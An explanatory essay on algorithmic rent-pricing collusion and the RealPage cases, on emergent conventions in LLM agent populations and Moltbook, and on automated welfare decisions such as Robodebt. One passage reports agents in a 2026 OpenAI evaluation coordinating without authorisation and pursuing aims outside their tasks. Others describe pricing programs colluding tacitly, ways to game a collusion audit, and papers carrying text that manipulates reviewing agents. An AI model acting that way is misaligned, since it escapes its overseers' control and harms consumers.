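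In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim matched records of which American property managers used rent-setting software to data on apartments from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in slumps than other buildings in the same market. But rents were also higher where more landlords used the software, even in buildings without it. The researchers then compared a model in which each landlord maximised its own profit with one in which landlords priced jointly, and the joint-pricing model fitted the rents better. A 2024 version of the paper estimated the extra rent at about $25 a month per apartment. That estimate depends on a model of what competitive rents would have been, which nobody could observe.

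Algorithmic collusion is also hard to notice. A rent that is $25 too high looks like any other rent, whereas trading software can visibly disrupt a market within minutes, as in the flash crash of 2010.

### Shared data and separate learning

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but not from reaching the same high price by watching one another, which lawyers call tacit collusion. Two programs that separately learn to avoid price wars therefore fall outside the law as it is usually understood, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. People could notice the high prices and trace their cause, but still have no way to stop them under that law.

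Software that pools rivals' confidential data is more open to legal challenge. A court may find an agreement where competitors give private information to one supplier and follow the recommendations it derives from that information, even if they never speak to each other. The case against RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, rests on this argument. In October 2022 ProPublica reported on how the software used data from competing landlords, and renters soon began to sue. The suits named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords had used the software for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

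RealPage denied the renters' claims. It argues that landlords are always free to reject a recommendation and that the software recommends lower rents as well as higher ones (Patterson Belknap, *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026). The Justice Department, which sued in August 2024, alleged that the software had features that limited rent decreases and aligned the prices of competing users. A landlord's freedom to refuse also matters less if most landlords accept most recommendations.

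### The federal settlement

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would bar the software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends rents. RealPage would still be allowed to train the underlying models on nonpublic data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. The models would not be allowed to estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

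A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as preliminary in its summary and final in its headline. The headline is correct, since a July filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the final judgment as already entered. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argues the judgment does not end the states' own claims. RealPage says it leaves them with nothing to pursue.

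The settlement's limits stop a landlord from learning through the software what the building across the road charged last week, but they don't stop many landlords from using the same program. Wu and Zeevi cite work by Cao and Hu (2026) in which a shared AI model produces above-competitive prices because the sellers' prices move together. The limits also don't cover publicly advertised rents, and in simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, a rival's current price was the most useful information for collusion. The settlement should therefore show whether private data caused most of the harm. If rents in markets with many RealPage users stay high after the data is gone, most of the harm came from something else.

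Renters have also obtained money through settlements. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. Strupp reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. At Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month, the fund would repay one year's extra rent on about 1.2 million apartments, before lawyers' fees. The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for a trial in the District of Columbia that might have produced a verdict.

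### New laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on pricing algorithms without waiting for a verdict. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry and covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. Firms may not use one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. A program that only one firm uses falls outside the definition, even if it has learned to avoid price wars.

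New York's law, in effect since December 2025, is narrower and stricter. It applies to landlords and targets software that performs a "coordinating function" by combining data from different owners to recommend rents or other lease terms. Morgan Lewis advises in *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) that software using one landlord's own data is generally safe. Landlords and software companies can both be liable if they act knowingly or with reckless disregard, so a landlord who doesn't ask where a recommendation comes from risks liability.

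RealPage challenged the law on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision that forbids landlords from setting rents based on the software's recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she held that a recommended price is commercial speech even when software generates it. A state may restrict such speech only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well, and she thought RealPage would likely show that this one does not. She called the decision a close call. The attorney general has asked her to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has opposed the request.

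If the reasoning stands, laws that restrict what software may recommend will be harder to defend. The federal judgment mainly limits the data that goes into the software, but RealPage consented to it, so it did not face the same challenge. Within three years of the first news reports, New York's legislators had noticed a problem, identified a cause and agreed on an aim, but for now they lack a means of achieving it that the courts will allow.

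### Auditing a seller's data

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline, Long and Zhang, proposes testing the results of pricing programs that learn separately, without asking whether anyone agreed to anything. The test is a statistical audit based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices. A colluding seller shows regret in the data because it keeps passing up the chance to undercut its rival, while a competitive seller shows little because it already charges the most profitable price given what its rivals are doing.

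The audit looks separately at all the days on which the seller charged a particular price and asks whether another price would have earned more on those days. Take a seller that charges 10 on busy days and 6 on quiet days, with equally many of each. The profits per day would be:

| | Price 6 | Price 8 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy days | 90 | 140 | 120 |
| Quiet days | 100 | 70 | 50 |

The seller earns 120 on busy days and 100 on quiet ones, an average of 110. The best single price, 8, would have brought in only 105 a day, so a simple test that compares the seller with the best fixed price finds no regret. But the seller would have averaged 120 if it had charged 8 whenever it charged 10 and kept its price of 6 unchanged. Its regret under the stricter test is therefore 10 a day, which computer scientists call swap regret or calibrated regret.

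*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows why the stricter test is needed. It constructs a market in which one seller manipulates another's learning program into charging high prices much of the time. Both sellers profit, and both would pass the simple test.

An auditor knows what the seller earned at the prices it charged, but not what it would have earned at others. The original audit addresses this by requiring the pricing program to occasionally choose each possible price at random. The seller gives the auditor its prices, its sales and the probability with which it chose each price, but need not share its source code. The auditor can then estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2025 version allows sellers to never charge some prices. For those prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller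 passes if its regret is still low.

The test passes sellers whose regret is below a chosen limit and fails those whose regret is more than twice that limit, with a small probability of error. It needs a lot of data. Halving either the limit or the probability of the rarest price quadruples the number of rounds required. The limit must be low because serious collusion can involve little regret. In the market described earlier, a firm charging 1.70 passes up a gain of only 0.017 a round, about 6% of its profit, while collecting 71% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

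A seller can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. The auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's costs and passes the seller if any cost in that range would make its prices competitive. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices. The programs failed the audit when the range was narrow and passed when it extended far enough above the true cost. In the market with a true cost of 1, a price of 1.70 would be exactly competitive if the cost were 1.26, so an auditor who could not rule out 1.26 would have to pass both firms. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that an automatic test was meant to avoid.

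Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, because a seller that charges too much out of ignorance also has high regret. Hartline accepts this, since his test is meant to determine whether a seller competes, not what it intended. The audit is also poorly suited to a case like RealPage, because it allows sellers to hold private information correlated with their rivals' information and treats the best use of it as competitive. Two landlords who received the same confidential data could therefore pass, provided neither could have earned more by charging a different rent, even if a court held that sharing the data was illegal.

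## How AI agents form conventions and organisations of their own

Pricing programs influence one another almost entirely through prices. AI agents built on large language models can also exchange messages, divide up work and pick up one another's habits. When many of them interact for long enough, they can settle on shared practices that no person chose. Researchers have studied this in simulations of up to 100,000 agents and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

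### The naming game

A convention is a shared practice that could just as well have been different, such as the word a group uses for an object. The naming game is a simple model of how a convention can arise without a central rule. Two members of a population meet at random, and one says a word for an object. If the listener knows the word, both forget every alternative. If not, the listener adds it to the words they know. At first, different pairs agree on different words. But listeners are more likely to know a word that happens to be slightly more common, so more members keep it.

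In a simplified version with two words, everyone adopts the word they heard most often in their last three meetings. If 60% of the population says M, the chance of hearing M at least twice is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. In the following rounds, M's share rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. From an exact tie, a chance imbalance can start the same shift towards either word.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of the game. They tested four models, mostly in populations of 24 agents running on the same model. Two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a population beyond its partner. The populations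 nevertheless converged on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models. Populations of 200 converged about as quickly.

### A bias that single agents do not have

Groups of agents settled on some letters far more often than others, so the letters were not interchangeable. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A because single agents already preferred it. But groups also developed a bias in cases where single agents showed no preference.

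When agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. They chose it 48.7% of the time in the second interaction and 56.3% in the third. The model was reacting differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. After failing first with Q and then with M, an agent chose M 55% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would choose M 45% of the time after failing first with M and then with Q, but Llama 3.1 chose it 85% of the time. Once M was slightly ahead, successful matches reinforced its lead.

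A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would not notice this bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues could trace its cause because they could give the model any history and record its choice.

They also measured how many dissenters it takes to overturn a convention. After a population had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters.

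Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They showed the instructions to 14 models, most of which identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models may therefore have been reproducing published research from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned all responded as if they were facing a single partner. If agents had just repeated their first successful choice, different pairs would have stuck to different choices and the population would never have agreed.

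The reply is more convincing about the bias and the tipping points than about convergence, since knowing the game wouldn't lead an agent to prefer M. The objection also matters less for steering than for social science, because a population that learned from textbooks how to form conventions still ends up with a convention that nobody chose.

### Larger groups and who talks to whom

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the bias doesn't simply grow or shrink as a population gets larger, and that the pattern differs between models. A test on a small group may therefore mislead an operator who plans to run a large one.

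Which agents can meet each other can also affect which convention wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They used recorded choice probabilities from four models because querying the models each time would have cost too much. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word usually won whatever the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in every run with more than 1,000 agents when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

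Networks also changed how easily dissenters could overturn a convention. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of dissenters needed was 16% when they held random positions, 35% when they held the least connected positions and only 3% when they held the best connected. A platform that decides which agents can contact each other can therefore influence their conventions, but so can anyone who takes over a few well-connected agents.

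In these games it makes no difference to anyone which word wins. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions instead. They told one agent at a time what the other agents in a group of 50 supported, then asked it to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the chance of choosing the first position well in almost all cases:

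P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here *m* is the share of the group supporting the first position minus the share opposing it, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and 90% of the group opposes the position that the agents lean towards. If *h* is 0.2, an agent would choose that position 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 8% of the time in this one. That is less than the 10% who already support it, so most of the group continues to oppose it. If *h* is 0.3, an agent would choose it 12% of the time, which is more than 10%, so support gradually grows.

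By this formula, groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. The effects of a temporary influence can also be hard to reverse. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and the group of 50 switched sides. It did not switch back after they removed those agents, even though the agents in these simulations could not remember earlier rounds. The agents also could not argue, and "misaligned" means only that a group ends up opposing what it would have chosen from an even split.

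### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. A person sets up each agent, usually writes a description of its personality, and can prompt it at any time. Within days, posts had announced a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and claimed that their authors were inventing a secret language. News media worldwide covered the posts.

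In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this came from people. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody prompts should post at a steady rate. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests an autonomous agent; 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human prompting; and the rest were ambiguous.

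None of the six most famous stories began with a clearly autonomous account. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" matched wording in the platform's instructions. Four accounts, which Li thinks one person controlled, wrote about a third of all comments. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents.

Posting rhythm is an imperfect clue to whether a human is prompting an agent, because an owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals and a faulty server can make an unprompted agent post irregularly. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 37% overall. However, Li explains a surge of regular accounts over the following days by saying that they did not need to be reconnected, which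 contradicts the reasoning behind the check. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public records alone are not enough to determine how much of the activity humans prompted.

The agents' routine behaviour provides more evidence of order. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human forums. Language models learn from human forums, so this resemblance is weak evidence that the agents built an order of their own. The agents also seldom formed relationships. When one commented on another's post, the other returned the comment about 1% of the time, by Li's count, compared with 20–30% in human networks.

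People continued to influence the agents after the first weeks. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June. It measured variety as the average distance in meaning between an account's posts in one week. Two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart by this measure. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and agents 0.49, and the agents' figure fell further during their first weeks. The agents that stayed varied tended to have owners who valued originality and gave them new material when they became repetitive. One owner widened his agent's subject from affordable food to finance when he noticed that it kept responding to the same things. The study was observational, so it cannot show that the owners' efforts caused the variety.

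People therefore seem to have started most of the spectacular episodes, while agents produced much of the routine imitation and norm enforcement, using personalities their owners had written and a feed the platform had designed. Li's percentages come from classifying accounts by timing and do not measure how much of the social order each side created. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing system is yet a full society of agents, which it says would require members with their own objectives, common rules, autonomy, and sustained large-scale interaction. People noticed the apparent order on Moltbook almost at once, but many misjudged its cause.

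### Designing rules for populations of agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during an evaluation developed shared conventions and a division of labour that nobody had planned. They also pursued aims outside their assigned tasks.

Petter Törnberg, who co-wrote the objection to the naming-game experiment, opens *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* with this incident. He argues that aligning each model with human purposes does not determine what a population of them will do, because the result also depends on rules about who may take part, what they know, what earns a reward and who decides. The same agents could behave very differently under different rules. The network and opinion simulations support this, though only for simple choices.

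Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science carried out by AI agents.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Possible rule for AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Agents use shared resources without adding to them | Operators must review papers before submitting their own |
| Accountable authority | Editors favour some operators or become entrenched | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
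| Separate functions | One decision serves conflicting purposes | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important |
| Independent judgement | Agents built on the same model repeat its errors | Reviewers use different models and record their verdicts before seeing others' |
| Criticism and correction | Later work builds on mistakes | The journal rewards replication and links corrections to work that relied on the error |
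| Human direction | A capable group pursues aims nobody approved | People set research goals and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Rules have unplanned effects | People compare rules by experiment and revise them |

Törnberg has a stake in this approach because he runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for AI researchers that puts five of these principles into practice. Its rule on reciprocal contribution addresses a long-standing problem in scientific publishing: researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. Agents make this worse because they can write papers quickly and have no professional duty to review. The rule requires operators to earn credits for adequate reviews and use them to submit papers. If each paper needs three reviews and submitting it takes three credits, operators do as much reviewing as their submissions require.

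Operators could game this system by having their agents write shallow reviews to collect credits, or by approving each other's work. A paper might also contain text designed to manipulate the agent reviewing it. Honest newcomers may struggle to earn their first credits. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but this adds work. If a fraction *q* of all reviews, including reviews of reviews, is itself reviewed once, a paper that needs three reviews will require 3/(1 − *q*) in total, which is six when *q* is 0.5 and 30 when it is 0.9. Checking a small random sample would take less work, but it would deter bad reviews only if the penalty for being caught were large.

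### Agents that can be copied

Principles drawn from human institutions fit AI agents least well when they rely on penalties. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and settling disputes. Such rules work partly because a person who cheats cannot easily return as someone else. But an operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical one under a new name. Voting has a similar problem, because if each agent had one vote, whoever ran the most copies would win.

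Törnberg proposes holding the human or organisation behind the agents responsible and recording which model produced each contribution. This makes sanctions effective again wherever someone can verify who the operators are. Such verification can be hard. Moltbook, for example, had an average of 88 registered agents for every human account and a security flaw that let people post as agents they did not own.

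Even when the operators of AI agents are identified, the agents' judgements may not be independent. If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one reviewer provides. Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Agents' reviews still need to be independent, but counting reviewers is a much worse way to ensure this with agents than with people.

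Copying does make the principles easier to test. A researcher can run populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different rules, whereas countries with different laws also differ in their people, wealth and history. For example, Törnberg proposes comparing compulsory with voluntary reviewing, and independent verdicts with group discussion. Researchers could test these rules alone or in combination by planting known errors in papers and counting how many each population finds. They could separately check whether the agents keep to their assigned goals and avoid unauthorised coordination.

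The paper proposes this programme but reports no results from it. The simulations by Passaro and colleagues already follow the same logic by giving identical agents different networks, but a network is much simpler than a system of credits, appeals and penalties. Experimenters can reset their agents and start again, which nobody can do with a platform whose agents belong to thousands of owners. Such experiments can measure how well agents keep to an objective, but Törnberg accepts that they cannot show whether the objective is legitimate, so people still have to agree on it.

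## How automation moves decisions inside public agencies

Conventions among AI agents can form with hardly any people involved, but a tax office or benefits agency starts with written law and officials who apply it. When the agency automates, the law may stay the same while different people come to decide how it applies to a particular citizen.

Officials who deal with the public have discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and others in such jobs effectively make policy. No legislature can describe every case in advance, so these officials decide whether an applicant is fit for work, or whether a student's parents are really refusing to pay. Their decisions, and the routines they adopt to get through them when busy, make up the policy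 that people experience.

### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines officials' freedom to decide cases in two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for his own education.

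The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. A machine can take over a step only if the earlier steps supply information in a fixed form, so each piece of automation pushed the agency to standardise more of the assessment. By the early 1980s, officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. After a new law in 1986, a person judged a student's application only if the student objected.

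Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles the ordinary case. Discretion has passed to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn statutes into decision trees. They choose what a vague term means and which agency's records feed into which calculation. For the student grants system, they coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. Because the reading was built into the system, the error affected more cases than one clerk's misreading would have.

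Coded rules also make exceptions harder. An official can relax a rule in a single case, but relaxing a coded rule requires changing the system for everyone. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced cameras and a central computer system. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

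One advantage of removing officials' discretion is that they can no longer judge people by details such as whether they came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that decisions became legally sounder when software supported them fully, and that most errors arose where the support was partial and staff relied on it too much. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that computerised discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Coding a rule tends to protect people from officials' prejudice but hurt those whose circumstances the designers did not foresee. Where people have a right to object, only those who use it get a human's judgement.

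Dutch ministers and members of parliament approved the investments and the amended regulations one at a time. According to Bovens and Zouridis, nobody explicitly debated whether the whole transformation was desirable. Each step looked like new office equipment, so the politicians did not meet the first condition for steering the process, which is noticing it.

### Four forms of gradual change

Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney study how institutions can change a great deal without a sudden break. The names for the forms of change in this table come from Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010).

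| Form | What happens | Automated example |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add a new practice to an old one, and the addition gradually takes over | Computers that at first only printed Dutch grant decisions ended up making them |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Automatic administrative fines replaced criminal proceedings for Dutch speeding offences |
| Conversion | People turn an existing rule or resource to a new purpose | Australian officials had used tax records mainly to find cases worth investigating, and from 2015 used them to calculate debts |
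| Drift | A rule stays the same while its surroundings change, so its effects change | Australian software kept cancelling benefits automatically after parliament had made cancellation optional |

Drift usually means that a statute stays the same while society changes. In the Australian example, the statute changed but the code did not. Either way, drift is the hardest of the four to notice because it can happen without anyone acting.

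### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to try to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the government adopted it as a budget measure. It covered payments made as far back as 2010–11.

Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held figures that often covered a whole year. The software compared the two. When it had no fortnightly figures, it spread the tax office's total evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

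Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | True earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$150 |
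| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$150 |

The person received exactly what the law allowed. But averaging makes each payment in the half without work look A$450 too high, which creates a debt of A$5,850. Averaging also understates the person's income in the working half, but this does not cancel the debt because the person claimed nothing then.

Income averaging is accurate for anyone whose pay stays the same all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the later inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't have a standard full-time job, and that students' earnings are uneven partly because the academic and tax years don't line up.

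Recipients had to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had held five years earlier. According to Crikey, those who could not explain a discrepancy, or did not reply, received a debt. The government sent commercial debt collectors after them. Before the scheme, staff had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. By late 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ.

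In late 2014, before the first notice was sent, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated from averaged income did not appear to comply with the law. The government went ahead without amending the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so a ruling cleared one person's debt but did not stop the software from producing others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions struck down averaging in this way.

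In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the debt unlawful. The same month it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and that it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Most of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts.

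A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard that officials had ignored advice and serious questions about the scheme's legality. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The report made 57 recommendations, and a sealed chapter referred individuals for further investigation.

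The evidence it uncovered also reopened the question of compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026. This brought the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than all the unlawful debts combined. If the compensation had counted as income, it could have reduced recipients' benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed the exemption in September.

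By the end of 2016, people had noticed the problem and knew its cause, and ministers could have stopped the scheme on any day. But the government and recipients did not agree on the aim. The government wanted the savings, and recipients had no effective way to force it to stop until a court took up a case that the government could not win, which was too late for some families.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

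The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For more than a decade before 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the allowance for the whole year. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own share of €500, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back. Officials believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court upheld their reading until October 2019.

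From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores more closely before deciding whether to stop the allowance. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers advised it to compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

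The Australian software produced the false finding itself, while the Dutch software helped choose whom to investigate. Most of the harm in the Netherlands came afterwards, from a harsh interpretation of the law. Even if the risk model had been perfectly accurate, that interpretation would still have left families owing €10,000 over a dispute about €500.

### How much was the software's doing

Both cases also fit an ordinary account of policy failure, in which ministers want savings or a crackdown on fraud, officials suppress bad news, and the people who suffer are too poor to fight back. Much of the evidence supports this. The Australian government chose to average incomes and to put the burden of proof on recipients. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015. After the first outcry, the department redesigned its online system but kept averaging.

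Imagining the same policy without the software helps separate the effects of politics and automation. At the earlier pace of 20,000 investigations a year, staff would have needed 20 years to reach 400,000 people. Some staff would probably also have noticed that a claimant had been out of work for months and called the employer. The unlawful method came from politics, but automation made it possible to apply it at that scale and removed the people who might have hesitated over a case. The Royal Commission also judged that removing the human element at the start was a key factor in the harm.

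By the same test, software played a smaller part in the Dutch case. Without the risk model, officials would have investigated different parents, perhaps fewer of them foreigners, but they would have demanded repayment just as harshly.

### Welfare systems in the United States

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) compares six state and county systems and asks, among other things, who bears the consequences when each makes a mistake.

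Michigan launched MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, and within a few years the system had falsely accused about 40,000 people. It could label someone a fraudster without any human involvement and issue a demand for repayment with a substantial penalty. A single administrative decision started this, but undoing it took a legal settlement and an amended statute in 2017, a state Supreme Court ruling in 2022 and a US$20 million compensation settlement in 2024.

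Los Angeles County uses data from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, and offers those people help. If the prediction is wrong, the county has spent money on someone who would have managed alone. Dedyaev tracked six features over four years, including the quality of appeals and the point at which a person decides, and found that none shifted towards punishment.

Dedyaev argues that welfare systems tend to shift from support towards control and seldom shift back, because budgets reward what officials can count. Officials can easily announce money saved and frauds detected, but not a crisis that never happened. New York's labour department, for example, publicised more than US$36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. The auditors had no power to enforce their findings, and a bill on the system passed one chamber of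 the legislature but never reached a vote in the other.

Dedyaev's evidence supports the individual histories better than the general rule he draws from them. He picked the six cases because each illustrates part of the mechanism, so they cannot show how common the slide is, and he coded all of them alone. The study also attributes MiDAS to the pandemic at one point, although Michigan launched it seven years earlier. Washington State moved in the opposite direction through ordinary legislation. Its laws of 2018 and 2022 strengthened a programme for young people leaving foster care, which shows that statutes can lock in help as well as punishment.

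The comparison between Michigan and Los Angeles also needs care because the two systems do different jobs. A fraud detector always carries a risk of penalising the wrong person, which a programme that only hands out help does not. Michigan could still have required an official to confirm each finding, or waited until any appeal was over before collecting money. Either choice would have shifted much of the burden of errors to the state before the first accusation went out.

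### A change in the law that never reached the software

Australia has since had a second failure, in a system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to apply for jobs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the last and heaviest penalty. An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The computer then immediately cancelled the payment, and the person had to wait four weeks and apply again.

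Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the department "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed the word to "may". Officials now also had to decide whether a penalty was appropriate at all, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. Neither agency involved changed its software or procedures. Officials kept recording failures, the computer kept cancelling payments, and nobody exercised the discretion parliament had created.

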